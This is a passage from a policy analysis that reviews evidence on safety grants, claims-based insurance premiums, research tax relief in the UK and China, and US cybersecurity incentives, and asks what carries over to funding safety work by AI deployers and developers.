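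Such a high share is easier to justify for an insured employer than for an uninsured one, because the insured employer keeps only part of what the equipment saves.

Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls*, studied all 468 employers approved for grants between 2003 and 2009. They compared claims in the two years before and after each employer installed its equipment, counting only claims by workers the equipment was meant to protect. These workers made 1,982 claims before and 770 afterwards. Claim rates were already falling by 11% a year, and the equipment was associated with a further drop of 66% (95% confidence interval 42% to 81%). Claims involving lost work time fell by 78%, and the cost of claims per worker by 81%.

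The main weakness is that employers may have applied after unusually bad years, in which case claims would have fallen even without new equipment (*regression to the mean*). For most of the period, the insurer made this more likely by requiring applicants to have had at least one recent claim that the equipment could have prevented.

For a rough estimate of that rule's effect, suppose groups of 18 workers, the median size in the study, average 1.8 claims every two years, and claims happen at random. If the rule excluded only groups with no claims, the admitted groups would average about 2.2 claims, and that average would then fall back by 17%. If few of their claims were preventable, the fall could reach 36%. The rule alone therefore cannot explain a 66% drop, but employers choosing when to apply could have added to the drop.

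Two patterns suggest that the equipment helped. Claims did not jump in the year before the grant, and they kept falling in the second year after it. If claims had fallen only because a run of bad luck ended, they should have dropped just once. Wurzelbacher and colleagues conclude that regression to the mean may have contributed to the decline but was probably not the main cause. So the true effect is probably large, but smaller than 66%.

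Employers also reported the claims themselves and had a reason to make the programme look successful. They could have assigned some injuries to workers outside the protected group, but claims among those workers did not rise significantly. The consultants' visits may also have prevented some injuries, so funding alone might prevent fewer.

Ventilation was the exception, as claim costs rose at the eight employers that bought it. Lung disease can take years to develop, so two years of claims could not show whether the ventilation worked. A short study could similarly miss the benefit of an AI control meant to prevent rare disasters.

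The study measured injuries, so it does not show how many employers would have bought the equipment anyway. Three of its seven authors also worked for the insurer, which later expanded the programme partly because of the study's results. According to the CDC, the insurer quadrupled the yearly budget in 2014 and has since given $75 million to more than 2,500 employers, paying $3 for every $1 they contributed.

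The grants may have paid for themselves. The average employer received about $20,600 between 2003 and 2009. If claims cost $200 a year per worker, roughly the level before the grants, an 81% fall in a group of 49 workers (the study's average) would save the insurer about $7,900 a year, enough to recover the grant in less than three years. A commercial insurer with one-year policies might lose the customer before then. Wurzelbacher and colleagues suggest that such an insurer could require departing customers to repay the grant. AI insurers could do the same.

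### Do claims-based premiums prevent injuries or only claims?

An insurer can also reward safety without inspecting any equipment, by charging less to employers with fewer past claims. But an employer can then save money either by preventing injuries or by keeping them out of the insurer's records.

Ohio sets premiums using an *experience rating*, which compares each employer's past losses with the losses expected in its industry. The reward for safety is slow and diluted. Suppose new equipment protects 35% of a small employer's workers and cuts those workers' claim costs by 81%. If all its workers had similar costs before, the employer's total falls by 28%. The rating covers four years of claims, so the first good year lowers the average by only 7%, and premiums don't reflect this until at least 18 months after that year ends. Some employers also share a rating with a group, which dilutes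 the reward further. In the study, employers' own ratings fell modestly after the grants, but the group ratings did not fall.

Employers can improve their ratings without preventing injuries. Ohio lets them pay the first part of the medical bill for minor injuries, or keep paying an injured worker's wages, and the insurer does not record those costs. Wurzelbacher and colleagues also mention "safety bonuses" that discourage supervisors or workers from reporting injuries.

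The Ohio data cannot show which response is more common, because the study tested grants, not a change in how the insurer set premiums. A better test would compare claims with hospital records, which employers do not control. If claims fell after a change in premiums but hospital visits for work injuries did not, employers were probably suppressing claims. AI insurers would face the same problem if they based premiums on incidents that customers report.

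### How much research does a pound of tax relief buy?

In August 2008 the UK let more firms claim its generous research tax relief for small and medium-sized companies by doubling the limit on a firm's assets from €43 million to €86 million and raising the limits on sales and staff. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compared firms whose assets in 2007 were just below €86 million with firms just above. The two groups were similar before the change, and no other programme used the new limit, so the relief probably caused the differences that appeared later. This is a much stronger design than Ohio's comparison of the same employers before and after.

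Smaller firms could deduct an extra 75% of their research costs from taxable profits, and larger firms an extra 30%. At the main corporation tax rate of 28%, the extra deduction saved smaller firms 21 pence in tax per pound of research spending and larger firms 8 pence. The relief applied to all qualifying research, without the moving baseline in ARI's proposed AI credit.

| Who claimed the relief | Extra research per £1 of relief |
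|---|---|
| Smaller firms that deducted it from profits | £3.90 |
| Smaller firms that made losses and took cash | £2.90 |
| Larger firms | £1.90 |

Across all firms, the relief cost £962 million a year and led to £2.25 billion of extra research, or about £2.30 per pound. (The paper's text gives an overall ratio of about 1.3, which does not match these totals.)

The figure for larger firms is the least certain. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated it by taking the weakest response consistent with their data on firms near the limit and applying it to much larger companies.

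They also found that the relief raised patenting significantly only in industries where firms held little cash. The published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), again attributes the large effects to firms short of finance. The tax change coincided with the financial crisis, when borrowing was hard, but the effect on patents was still strong in 2015.

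A government study, HMRC's *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit*, estimates that a credit used mainly by larger firms produced £2.40 to £2.70 of extra research per pound of relief, which HMRC describes as a bigger effect than in the scheme for smaller firms. The study counted only firms that already claimed the credit, so it missed any that started doing research because of it. Both studies find that a pound of relief produces more than a pound of research, but they differ on which firms respond most.

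If AI safety spending responded as strongly as research spending did at the smaller UK firms, a 25% credit would more than triple it. With the weaker response assumed for large firms, safety spending would rise by about 50%, compared with 26% in the worked example. Even 50% may be too optimistic, because research can give a firm new products to sell, while much of the benefit of a safety control goes to outsiders.

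The UK study could also check that firms were not just relabelling other work, because patents rose along with reported research.

### How much of the reported research was real?

China offers tax cuts to firms that spend enough on research relative to sales. After a reform in 2008, firms with sales above 200 million yuan had to spend at least 3% of sales on research, and smaller firms had to spend at least 4% or 6%. Firms that qualified paid 15% tax on their profits instead of 25%.

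A hypothetical firm shows how strong this incentive is. It has sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 30 million, and research spending of 7.5 million, or 2.5% of sales. It needs another 1.5 million in research spending to qualify. Its after-tax profit rises by 1.7 million yuan even if it spends that money on research that produces nothing, and by 3 million if it instead relabels 1.5 million of office costs as research.

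Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found from tax records that many firms reported research spending at or just above the threshold for a tax cut. In 2011 the scheme raised reported research spending by 25% at large firms, 17% at medium-sized firms and 10% at small ones.

Chinese accounting rules class research as an administrative expense, and this helped Chen and colleagues detect relabelling. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, which suggests that firms had reported some of them as research. Chen and colleagues then modelled how firms choose between real research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled. That figure depends on the model, because tax records do not show what each firm really did. It is a share of all reported research, not of the increase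 that the scheme caused.

China's design may still waste less money than a flat credit when relabelling is easy. Firms had to apply for the tax cut and undergo a special audit, so officials could concentrate on fewer firms. In the model's simulations, this made relabelling more expensive and let the government buy real research at a lower cost. A flat credit did better when firms had little reason to relabel. A lower threshold or a larger tax cut attracted more firms that wanted to relabel.

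A similar tax cut for AI developers might go only to those that devote a set share of their research compute to safety. Auditors would then need to look most closely at how developers near that threshold classified work that serves both safety and capability.

### Cybersecurity grants with a rising match

In 2021 the US Congress authorised $1 billion over four years to help state and local governments defend their computer systems. States must pass at least 80% of the money to local governments. According to the grants website OpenGrants, recipients that applied alone had to pay at least 30% of a project's cost in the 2024 budget year and 40% in 2025. Governments in economic hardship could ask for a waiver.

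Government Technology reports that the rising match was meant to gradually end recipients' reliance on federal money. It also reduces the size of the project a government can carry out on a fixed budget. A town with $300,000 to spend could carry out a $1 million project when its share was 30%, but only a $750,000 project at 40%. According to StateScoop, one official told federal auditors that some places had to choose between paving roads and defending their networks.

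*DHS Implemented a Grant Program*, a 2025 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that 54 of the 56 eligible states and territories (counting Washington, D.C.) applied for funding in the first year and 55 in the second. By August 2024, the scheme had provided $172 million for 839 projects in 33 states and territories, or about $205,000 per project. For 2025, the last year Congress had authorised, FEMA (2025) offered $91.75 million and expected to make 56 awards.

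The grants paid for some controls that an outsider can check. According to OpenGrants, Tennessee's chief information officer told Congress that about $21 million had paid to secure almost 90,000 computers and other devices and train more than 21,000 local employees. From 2023, projects had to address a list of basic practices, including multi-factor authentication, encryption and backups.

GAO found that federal officials had followed the law when they reviewed applications, and that the seven applicants it examined met the requirements. It interviewed officials from nine states and territories, who liked the programme but worried about paying for projects after it ended. The audit is good evidence that the money went to eligible projects. It provides no evidence that the grants prevented attacks or reduced losses, which GAO did not set out to measure.

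Such an effect would be hard to isolate because nearly every state took part. Within a state, researchers could instead compare towns that received the same tool at different times. Recipients must also complete a yearly security questionnaire, but they assess themselves, so their scores might rise only because they have learned what to answer.

### Letting utilities charge customers for security

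FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment*, a 2023 rule from the US federal energy regulator, rewards electric utilities for voluntary security spending through the rates they charge for transmission and wholesale power. The utilities' customers fund this incentive, rather than taxpayers.

The rule favours spending that is easy to verify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Authorizes Targeted Utility Incentive Rate Options for Advanced Cybersecurity Investments* (2023) explains that the regulator began by presuming only two kinds of spending to be eligible, monitoring inside a utility's own network and taking part in a federal programme for sharing information about threats. A utility can ask for approval of other measures, but must justify them case by case.

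The regulator weakened the incentive before the rule took effect. It dropped a proposal to let utilities earn a higher profit rate on security investments, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Issues Cyber Incentives Order*, and excluded utilities that sell at market prices. In *FERC Approves Rate Incentives for Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), Morgan Lewis doubted whether the remaining incentive would lead to meaningful improvements.

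By September 2024 the rule had not achieved its main aim, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). One likely reason is that utilities with regulated rates can usually charge customers for reasonable security costs even without the rule. Because the rule did not offer a higher profit rate, it may have given them little reason to do the paperwork. The weak response also left researchers little chance to measure an effect on security.

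### What carries over to AI?

Ohio's programme is the best template for small AI deployers, such as rural hospitals, which often lack money and specialist staff. The programme supplied both. If a $40,000 grant covered three-quarters of a project and the hospital paid the rest, the total would buy about 530 hours of work at $100 an hour. That would be enough to audit about nine AI models at the rate of Stanford's audit. A consultant could check that the hospital had done the tests and set up monitoring.

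Frontier AI developers differ from all of these recipients. Chips and time limit their safety work more than money does, so they may respond less to part-funding than the cash-poor UK firms did. The UK and Chinese schemes also paid for research that could help firms compete with their rivals, whereas safety work might slow a developer down.

A fall in serious AI accidents would also be much harder to measure than a fall in workplace injuries. If 468 firms were all like the one in the worked example, they would have about 16 accidents a year without a refund and 12 with a 25% refund, but chance alone would typically change the yearly total by about four. Five such firms would have one accident every six years on average. Researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as errors in daily use or faults found in tests, and show that it predicts serious accidents.

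| Case | Can an outsider verify the control? | Are accidents frequent enough to measure? | Do recipients lack cash? | Are rivals racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio equipment grants | Yes, by inspecting the equipment | Yes | Probably many of the small employers | No |
| Ohio claims-based premiums | No check needed, since the insurer counts claims | Yes, but employers can keep some costs off the record | Probably some | No |
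| UK research relief | Partly; patents help to confirm the research | Not a safety scheme | Those that responded most probably did | Some compete, but research helps them |
| China's research tax cut | Partly; audits miss some relabelling | Not a safety scheme | Varies | Some compete, but research helps them |
| US state and local cybersecurity grants | Mostly, for tools such as multi-factor authentication | Probably, but GAO did not measure them | Many local governments do | No |
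| US utility security incentive | Yes, for the two listed kinds of spending | Probably not for major attacks | Less often, since customers pay through rates | No |
| Small AI deployers | Partly; test records and monitoring, but not careful reading | Yes for everyday errors, no for rare disasters | Often | Usually not |
| Frontier AI developers | Partly; security and required tests, but not good judgement | Not for catastrophes | Less than they lack chips and time | Yes |
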